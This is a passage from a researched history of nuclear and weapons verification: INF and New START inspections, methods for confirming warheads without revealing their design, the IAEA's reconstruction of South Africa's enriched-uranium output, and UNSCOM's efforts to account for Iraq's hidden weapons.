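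The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that, on request, Soviet crews wheeled out every SS-25 at these bases and left the garage roofs open for 12 hours while American satellites took photographs.

A photograph could not show what was inside a sealed canister, and an SS-20 would have fitted inside one made for an SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, inspectors could tell them apart by holding a neutron detector against the outside of the canister. In the summer of 1989, a special team had measured both kinds of missile at their bases to establish a benchmark. If a later reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark for the SS-25, the inspectors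 accepted that the canister held a permitted missile. If the difference was larger, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings showed.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

A plant in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres on the SS-20. An inspector at the gate had to detect this 20 cm difference through the wall of a canister inside a railcar.

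The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day that 22 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah, where the company Hercules had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Neither group could enter the plant it was watching. They patrolled the perimeter and checked vehicles leaving the gates, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. In Magna, they checked any vehicle carrying a missile stage or cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, and it named the Utah plant for reciprocity.

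At Votkinsk, the inspectors weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold an SS-20, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look inside. These openings were more likely to catch a large fraud than a small one. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented number). The inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of opening a single disguised SS-20, but a 67 percent chance of opening at least one if there were ten. Even ten extra missiles would have meant little to a country that was destroying 654 SS-20s, and a fraud large enough to matter would have been more likely to be caught. The inspectors were also to have an X-ray machine that could check every missile.

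### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The American machine, CargoScan, could show the length and diameter of a missile inside its canister. The two governments signed an agreement on its use in December 1989. In late February 1990, Soviet officials at Votkinsk objected to the operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of data on magnetic tape. No published American account includes their reason for objecting to the tapes, but they were probably concerned that American analysts could spend years studying a stored image of the SS-25, one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles.

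On 1 March, plant officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused because it hadn't yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The two sides compromised by parking the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it for eight days while their governments argued.

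On the evening of 9 March, the Soviet officials said they were taking the railcar away and would send out others without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet officials to open the canister, which they did. Two more railcars left that day after the inspectors checked them only by hand, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

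Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called this probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and reported that the administration feared conservatives would use the affair against the larger treaties it hoped to sign that year. The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going over the equipment with its operators. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the December agreement. By the end of March, the scanner was being used on railcars.

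The dispute was as much about protecting secrets as the one in Geneva, but now both sides had easy ways to keep it from escalating. They could park a railcar, open a canister, or refer the matter to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's standing body for disputes. Both governments also badly wanted the next agreement.

### START and New START

The two governments next signed START, in 1991, to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. It kept American inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk until it expired in December 2009. New START, signed in 2010, ended this permanent monitoring but kept most of the other inspection methods. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

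Each side gave the other a database listing its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations, and updated it every six months. Between updates, it sent notices when it moved a weapon or took one out of service. Every missile and bomber carried a *unique identifier*, a string of letters and numbers. Without these identifiers, a host could have shown inspectors ten missiles at one base, moved them overnight and shown them again at the next. Inspectors could also treat a single missile whose identifier was missing from the database as evidence of a violation, without having to find any other undeclared missiles.

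New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host removed its nose cone so that they could count the warheads. The host was allowed to cover the warheads during the count. The earlier START treaty had used a simpler rule, which assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads however many it carried. According to the US State Department, the two sides made 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

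New START repeated the ban on interfering with national technical means, which barred each party from blinding the other's satellites or hiding its launchers from them. Satellite images could show whether a base had roughly the declared number of launchers, and inspectors could check what the images couldn't show, such as the number of warheads under a nose cone. A party that cheated would have had to make its false declarations consistent with both the images and what inspectors saw on site.

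Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems. The systems detected any attempts at serious violations that came to light. This is a good record, but it would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

### How the inspections ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended, although the ban on the missiles was permanent. From 2014, the US State Department reported every year that Russia was violating the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The dispute concerned a cruise missile called the 9M729. Without inspections, the United States could rely only on its own intelligence, much of which it was unwilling to publish.

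Russia refused to let American inspectors examine the missile. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the American demands "extremely intrusive" and said any inspections should take place in both countries. He added that the United States had refused Russian requests to look inside American submarines under another treaty. Russia may have been worried about its secrets, or it may have been hiding a violation. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers. The Americans did not attend, saying that nobody could tell a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

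According to Perkovich, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He notes that the United States left the treaty on missile defence in 2002 while Russia was complying with it. Each government could therefore cite the other's record in later disputes.

New START lasted longer, but the two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin argued that the two countries had signed earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data, and the United States later stopped sending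 its own.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a press report that American and Russian envoys had instead informally agreed to respect them for six months. They point out that such a deal would have had no verification or agreed definitions, so each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon.

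American officials denied there was any such deal. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported in September that there was no sign of either country deploying extra warheads or launchers. This is more reassuring about launchers than about warheads, because each side can count the other's silos and submarines by satellite but needs inspectors to count the warheads under the other's nose cones. Lewis and Stein expected American submarines to go back to sea with more warheads, and thought the Russians would not know.

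Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The next day, Russia's Ryabkov said there was no basis for expecting talks soon. No negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States wants China included, but China answers that its arsenal is much smaller. RTVE cites an estimate of a little over 600 Chinese warheads.

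The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. It warns that this arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Inspections might be riskier for China than for the other two, because a country with fewer weapons has more to fear from an enemy that knows where they all are.

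### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors under these treaties counted missiles, launchers and objects mounted on missiles, but did not have to establish that a particular object was a nuclear warhead. Under New START, they could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the host declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. A treaty that limited warheads in storage, or required states to dismantle them, would need inspectors to confirm that the warheads were real. Otherwise, a state could send dummies to be dismantled and keep the real weapons.

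Inspectors can identify a warhead by its radiation, since plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies and plutonium also emits neutrons. But a detailed measurement would reveal how much material the weapon contains and how that material is arranged. A rival could use this information to look for weaknesses, and a country without nuclear weapons could use it to learn how to build one.

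One solution is to measure only a few *attributes*, properties that any warhead of a certain kind should have. For a plutonium weapon, inspectors might ask whether plutonium is present, whether it is of weapons grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. Gamma rays show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material. The bursts of neutrons from plutonium-240 show how much of that isotope there is, and the two results together give the total. If a detector found 180 g of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the object would contain 3,000 g of plutonium-239, or about 3.2 kg altogether. With an agreed minimum of 2 kg, it would pass. (All these numbers are invented.)

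But a plain lump of plutonium weighing 3.2 kg would also pass. A *template* test is harder to cheat. Inspectors record the radiation pattern of a warhead they have good reason to believe is genuine, then compare later warheads of the same type with it. However, they need a genuine warhead to start from, and somebody has to store the recorded pattern, which is itself secret.

Both methods therefore need an *information barrier*, a device that measures the secret object and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device contains no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors have to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that turns the light green on command. The host will not let the inspectors take the device home after the measurement, because it may have retained secrets. One remedy is to build several identical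 devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also test the device beforehand on unclassified material with known properties.

Governments have tried this several times. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its shape or exact composition. They settled on the attributes described above. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an attribute system with an information barrier, demonstrating it on a plutonium component from a real weapon. The three parties also drafted a model legal agreement, but they ended the project in 2002, and neither country ever placed material under the arrangement. A Russian laboratory demonstrated its own system in 2009.

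Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in inspections of nuclear warheads. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium in a mock weapon, and the jointly designed information barrier had to recognise it. The next year, Norwegian inspectors practised managed access at a British nuclear weapons site. The exercises tested how people would behave and whether the two countries could build a device that both trusted, but cobalt is much easier to identify than a warhead of unknown design.

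### A measurement with nothing to hide

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed instead a measurement that would never record the secret, leaving nothing for a barrier to protect. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

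The inspectors shine neutrons through a warhead onto detectors behind it. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. But the host has secretly preloaded each detector with enough counts to bring every total to the same figure for a real warhead. In this invented example, the figure is 1,000, and the fake warhead has a lighter metal in front of detector A.

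| Detector | Secret preload | Counts through a genuine warhead | Total | Counts through the fake | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see 1,000 at every detector and learn nothing about its design, while with the fake, detector A shows 1,100. These counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number, about 32 here, so an excess of 100 would happen by chance about once in 1,300 measurements. Running the neutron source ten times as long, with preloads ten times as large, would increase the excess to 1,000 but the standard deviation to only 100.

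Random variation in the neutron counts could also reveal the secret. If the preload at detector A were always exactly 700, only the 300 neutrons that came through the warhead would vary, with a standard deviation of about 17. Inspectors could repeat the measurement and estimate the 300 from that spread. The host therefore varies the preload randomly around 700, so that the total has the same spread at every detector.

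A dishonest host might set the preload at A to 600 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors measure a trusted reference warhead alongside the one they are checking. The host supplies two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which warhead. If the host has prepared a special set for the fake, it has a 50 percent chance of ending up behind the reference. Detector A then shows 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the fake. After ten rounds with new detectors, a cheating host has one chance in 1,024 of escaping detection.

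The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could distinguish between arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without revealing the arrangements. No government is publicly known to have used the method on a warhead.

The method also requires inspectors to find a genuine reference. If the host supplies a fake reference and matching fakes, every total will come out at 1,000. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves from a missile on active duty, where a dummy would weaken the host's own defences. They would need access to the missile and an unbroken chain of seals and cameras from the base to the measuring room, similar to those IAEA inspectors use for plutonium.

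## South Africa: verifying a bomb programme already dismantled

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and removed the uranium from all of them before it told anyone they existed. IAEA inspectors had to rely largely on the records of a plant that had already shut down to work out how much bomb material the country had ever made and whether it had declared all of it.

### From dismantlement to disclosure

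The bombs were gun-type weapons, the simplest kind, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) enriched the uranium at a pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, and completed the first bomb in 1979. The state arms company, Armscor, built the other five at a nearby site called Circle.

President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs. This account of what followed draws on Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee in charge. The plant stopped on 1 February 1990, and engineers began taking the bombs apart that July. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September, and gave the IAEA its first declaration on 30 October. The declared amount of highly enriched uranium is still secret, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation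 Studies (2019) cites expert estimates of about 800 kg.

The declaration did not mention that much of this uranium had come from bombs. Stumpf argues that it didn't have to, because the treaty applies only from the day a state joins. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to inspect the former programme.

De Klerk's claim that South Africa had fully dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty doesn't quite fit the dates. By Stumpf's own account, Armscor returned the last of the uranium to the AEC on the night of 5 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who served on the IAEA team, adds in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that Circle kept the bombs intact apart from the uranium until 1993, in case the government wanted to revive the programme.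 The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993. Officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before the speech.

### Reconstructing what the plant had made

In September 1991, before South Africa had officially disclosed its bombs, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the country's declaration was complete. Measuring the declared uranium could not show whether any had been left out, so the inspectors needed their own estimate of the enrichment plant's total output.

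One method was to balance the uranium-235. Enrichment doesn't create any of this isotope, but only moves it from one stream of uranium to another:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 300 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.71 percent uranium-235, and its enriched product contains 600 kg of that isotope (both quantities are invented). The feed contained 2,130 kg of uranium-235, so the other 1,530 kg should be in about 299 tonnes of depleted uranium, at an average of 0.51 percent. If the operator measures that average as 0.50 percent, 30 kg will appear to be missing, which is more than one significant quantity. An error of 0.05 percentage points would make six bombs' worth appear to be missing.

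South Africa's records were prone to errors of this sort. More than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium together contained far more uranium-235 than the enriched uranium did. Stumpf explains that, because the material was worth so little, the operators had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analysed them accurately enough for later safeguards checks.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" at the pilot plant and at a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power reactors. Neither this report nor the 1993 one gave the size of the discrepancies in kilograms. South African officials refused to publish how much highly enriched uranium they had made, arguing that disclosure would not serve non-proliferation because all the material was stored in one place. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental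 group, independently estimated the output. He saw little sense in the secrecy, but thought it more important to understand the discrepancies thoroughly.

The inspectors also asked how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made while it was running. They checked records of which stages were working against the registers of feed and product, and against electricity bills going back to 1980. A secret production run would have used power and feed, so to hide it the operators would have had to falsify several sets of records consistently.

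This method had to account for the plant's poor performance. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, notes that the plant made less weapon-grade uranium than expected. Hiding part of the output would have produced the same figures, but the logs contained innocent explanations. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and the operators withdrew no more highly enriched product until July 1981. For about half of 1986 the plant made reactor fuel instead. The AEC also handed over technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process.

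The inspectors were lucky that the logs had survived, because safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years and many of these went back to the mid-1970s. They examined thousands of the logs and questioned AEC officials about particular periods of operation and shutdown.

By September 1993, after 21 months of work, the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk to a size that the agency considered normal for old operating records. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced the declared amount of highly enriched uranium and that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with the feed.

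This is good evidence, because many kinds of record agreed with one another and with the inspectors' own samples. But nearly all the records came from the organisation under inspection, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the figures. Stumpf says that the IAEA's General Conference gave a "positive verdict", but in its resolution the conference only took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain fully transparent.

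### Looking for the bombs

South Africa had invited the inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". In 1992, acting on information it had received, the team asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. It found a corrugated-metal building that its hosts described as a store and workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there.

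That was correct, because South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test at Vastrap. But the building was almost certainly the shed that, according to Stumpf, officials put up in 1987 over one of two shafts dug for an underground test. The inspectors were right about the uranium and may have stood over a test shaft, but they could not report a weapons programme.

After de Klerk's speech, teams of about a dozen people made three longer visits between April and August 1993. Most of them worked on the uranium. The others compared the logbooks kept as each bomb was built with handwritten lists of the parts engineers later removed, and checked the identification numbers on surviving parts against both. The records also showed that Armscor had returned all the enriched uranium the AEC had sent it. In July inspectors watched workers fill the two shafts with sand and plug them with reinforced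 concrete.

The verification had gaps. Armscor had kept no record of dismantling the first bomb, which it had intended only for a demonstration test. Neither Armscor nor the AEC had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because they considered it ordinary metal. South Africa also would not take questions about foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs.

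Most IAEA staff were not allowed to see the bomb designs, because the agency must not spread knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Kelley, who had a US clearance, was the only employee who could see them, although a Russian contractor helped in June. Kelley conducted the design interviews and gave the Director General a statement of his findings without the details. In effect he was a human information barrier, and the agency had to take his word for what he had seen.

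The same concern led the team to recommend destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and then the archive records after three months. This made it harder to copy the bombs, but also harder to check the inspectors' work. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley's (2023) first lesson for future cases is to preserve evidence until inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

The IAEA kept the team's notes and photographs locked up in Vienna and shared them with no member state. When staff looked for the detailed records in 2004, they found almost none. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the next year. Kelley's account, written partly from memory, is therefore one of the main sources on what the inspectors did, and he is the only witness on some technical points.

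### Nineteen years to the broader conclusion

The 1993 finding left the low-enriched uranium unresolved. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work on it continued and that South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002. In 2004 a special IAEA mission returned to the programme's main sites and to others that could have supported it, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff again. In 2010, nineteen years after South Africa joined the NPT, the agency drew its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

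*Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995) reported an allegation that South Africa had built 16 bombs and that right-wing extremists held ten of them. Ten more bombs would have needed at least 250 kg of uranium-235, and probably about twice that, because gun-type bombs use it so inefficiently. A shortfall of that size is hard to reconcile with the operating records, and no such bomb has ever been found.

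Kelley raises a more plausible worry about what happened to the programme's skills. In 1993 Circle was making magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, but he doesn't show that any magnets reached Khan. The inspectors had agreed not to ask about the foreign suppliers of South Africa's programme, so they were less likely to discover such links.

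### Project Coast

South Africa also had a secret military programme for chemical and biological weapons, Project Coast. It began in 1981 under an army doctor, Wouter Basson, and worked through front companies. Busch and Pilat write that the country ended it in 1995, "reportedly destroying all deadly agents". *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that only the nuclear programme went through international verification.

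No agency could inspect Project Coast as the IAEA had inspected the bomb programme. The OPCW did not yet exist, and the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. British and American officials questioned the government about the programme, but only in private. Inspectors also could not have accounted for bacteria as the IAEA had accounted for uranium. A laboratory can regrow a culture from a tiny sample, so even a perfect record of past production would not have shown what was left.

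Much of what the public learned came from the police and the courts. According to military records, an aircraft dropped the chemical stocks into the sea in January 1993, with no international inspectors watching. When police arrested Basson on drug charges in 1997, they found trunks of project documents. The next year, scientists told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had prepared poisons to kill individuals. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002. The Washington Post reported in 2003 that a former head of the project's biological laboratory had offered American officials a genetically modified bacterium, so at least some of the cultures appear to have survived. It is still unclear how much the programme made, how often its products were used, and whether all of them were destroyed.

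### Why South Africa cooperated

By 1989 the government had little use for its bombs. It had wanted them mainly as a deterrent while it fought Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola, but that war was ending. Kelley argues that the bombs had never been much use, because a safety defect left the armed forces without a usable one from 1982 to 1988. Joining the NPT offered a way out of diplomatic isolation. The government also expected to lose power once black South Africans could vote, and Kelley says it wanted to leave a clear record. Critics have long suspected that it also did not want Nelson Mandela to inherit a bomb.

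Busch and Pilat note that the South African case is "often referenced as a potential model for WMD disarmament". It deserves that reputation for the inspectors' methods. VERTIC (2021), a London verification organisation, calls it the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme had made outside safeguards. Other countries could follow the same method if they kept their operating records.

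The politics would be much harder to copy. South Africa had decided to disarm before any inspector arrived, so each logbook it handed over helped its case. A state that is undecided, or being forced to disarm by outsiders, has less reason to look for old records.

The coming change of government also helped, because anyone who hid a bomb in 1991 would have had to keep it secret from the people who took office in 1994. Many of them had spent their lives fighting the old regime and would have had strong reason to reveal the bomb. Few governments that give up weapons expect their opponents to take over their records.

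South Africa also had much less to fear from inspectors than most states do, because its bombs were gone and no enemy was waiting to attack the sites. The trade-off between transparency and security still applied to delivery systems, which South Africa refused to discuss because the ceasefire in Angola was recent and it worried about a renewed threat.

Project Coast is further evidence against treating South Africa as a general model of openness. The government was closing Project Coast and the bomb programme in the same years, but it opened only the bomb programme to international inspectors.

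Busch and Pilat complain that the IAEA makes too little use of special inspections. Kelley writes that the agency has used them so rarely, with Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 as minor exceptions, that it has in practice given up the right to them. Stumpf thinks that special inspections easily become confrontational and that an open invitation works better. The visits to South Africa began tensely, because most of the inspectors had come straight from Iraq and expected lies, while their hosts feared that the team would destroy their buildings. Within a day or two the two sides were cooperating. Informal visits cause fewer crises, but they depend on a host who wants the inspectors to succeed.

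Even with such a host, the agency took almost two years to account for the highly enriched uranium from one small plant. A larger programme would leave more room for doubt. If a country had produced 100 tonnes, a 1 percent uncertainty would be a tonne, enough for about 40 bombs.

Other governments had to decide how much of the remaining doubt to tolerate. They let South Africa keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards, whereas the United States later removed even a storage cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. Kelley attributes the difference to trust, which is not a criterion in the IAEA's rules. Under those rules, any country that complies with its safeguards agreement may hold weapon-grade uranium.

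## Iraq, 1991–2003: disarmament that could not be proved

Many of the inspectors who arrived warily in South Africa had come straight from Iraq, where officials had lied to them about a nuclear programme much larger than outsiders had suspected. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. When it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it was also making biological weapons and enriching uranium. An American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait in February 1991. Over the next year or so, Iraq got rid of nearly all its banned weapons, but it destroyed many in secret, along with the records. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

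### The ceasefire terms

Security Council Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 km. It then had to let inspectors remove or destroy them. The IAEA formed an Action Team for the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, for everything else.

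The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States could veto that agreement, so Iraq could comply in full and still remain under sanctions.

Braut-Hegghammer (2023), who has studied captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists, recounts that when Iraq prepared its first declaration, the scientists advised full disclosure because programmes with thousands of employees were too big to hide. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's powerful son-in-law, overruled them. According to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), Kamel told Jafar D. Jafar, a leading nuclear scientist, to write only about "the activities that are known already". Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles, left out its enrichment plants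 and denied having any biological weapons.

### The enrichment programme

The nuclear part of this story lasted about ten weeks. In late June 1991, inspectors led by the American David Kay were trying to enter a military base when they caught a convoy leaving it. Braut-Hegghammer puts the convoy at 85 trucks. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme.

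The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by sending electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a curve. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than uranium-238, so it curves more tightly. In Iraq's larger machines, the atoms travelled half a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres, and the two isotopes landed about 15 mm apart, in separate collectors. American engineers had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but then abandoned them as wasteful, and few people expected anyone to try them again.

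Iraq had made little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium this way, far below weapon grade, and was also working on centrifuges. Pauly notes that Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the nuclear inspections, both think Iraq would probably have had a bomb in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

For years, IAEA inspectors had visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, about twice a year to check the declared reactors and fuel, and had found the accounts in order. Scientists were researching enrichment in other buildings there that the inspectors had no right to enter on a routine visit. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

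Iraq also planned to misuse material that the IAEA was monitoring. After the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months. Scientists were to cut up safeguarded reactor fuel and extract its highly enriched uranium. Inspections were months apart, so they might have finished before anyone recounted the fuel, but the coalition's bombing stopped them.

These discoveries led to the Additional Protocol, which gave the agency milder versions of some of the powers imposed on Iraq after its defeat, for use in other countries.

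Iraqi officials kept hiding what they thought the inspectors had missed. In September 1991 they held Kay's team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents on bomb design. At Rashdiya, the centrifuge laboratory, they stripped the building to its frame, dug away the topsoil and rebuilt it, leaving no detectable uranium.

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

In the summer of 1991, Iraqi units secretly destroyed most of the weapons that Iraq had not declared. They blew up missiles and bombs, buried the pieces and got rid of paperwork. The CIA concluded in 2004 that the aim was to make Iraq's false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense", as Pauly reports. Iraq admitted some of this destruction in March 1992, but by then it had little evidence left to prove it.

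UNSCOM wanted to know what remained:

weapons left = made or imported − used in the war with Iran − destroyed under supervision − destroyed in secret

UNSCOM had witnessed the supervised destruction, but the other figures came from Iraqi records, Iraqis' memories and rubble. Its final report, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), shows how badly wrong the sum could be.

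Iraq had made 1,550 R-400 bombs and said it had secretly destroyed more than 1,000 of them, including 157 filled with biological agents. The explosions had destroyed about 500 so thoroughly that inspectors could not count them. UNSCOM asked for the records of the bombs' parachute tail sections, which would at least show the most bombs Iraq could have assembled.

Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent just after the war, and that their contents would have spoiled long ago. But UNSCOM sampled a dozen mustard shells recovered from an old store, and after seven years the mustard was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

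The biggest gap came from a document that inspectors found in July 1998 and Iraqi officials took back. According to its figures, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If those figures were right, up to 6,000 more bombs could have remained in 1991.

None of this was evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. An army can easily miscount its bombs in an eight-year war, but a government hiding 6,000 bombs would have produced the same discrepancy. With so many records gone, UNSCOM could not tell which had happened. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq had kept banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, reasonably, because Iraq controlled most of the evidence.

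### The missing growth medium

Biological weapons were the hardest to account for because bacteria multiply. UNSCOM made more progress by tallying growth medium, the nutrient powder in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had bought it abroad, so the sellers had records.

In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for this powder and for the equipment that went with it. The Middle East Policy Council dates the breakthrough to late that year, when UNSCOM learned that a purchasing office under the ministry for military industry had been importing the powder. By early 1995 UNSCOM's figures were roughly these:

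39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found unused = 17 tonnes missing

Iraq said the powder was for hospitals, which use it to diagnose infections. UNSCOM estimated that Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. At that rate 17 tonnes would have lasted at least 85 years, but the powder keeps for only a few. Hospitals also buy it in small jars, because it spoils once opened, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 kg or more. Officials then claimed they had sent the missing powder to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there in 1991.

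The import total is uncertain. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts it at 42 tonnes, which would leave 20 tonnes missing. The three-tonne discrepancy does not make Iraq's hospital story any more credible, because hospitals used only a small fraction of that amount in a year and far more was missing under either figure.

Saddam's advisers discussed the problem in May 1995, at a meeting they recorded. Kamel asked how Iraq could "close" the matter of the 17 tons without admitting that it had put biological agents into weapons. Pauly takes the 17 tons to be biological agents, but the figure matches the amount of missing powder. Around the same time, Iraq said it would settle the biological questions only after UNSCOM had closed all the other files (United Nations 1995).

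On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied weaponising them. Ekéus told reporters that Iraq had now provided information on the 17 tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995).

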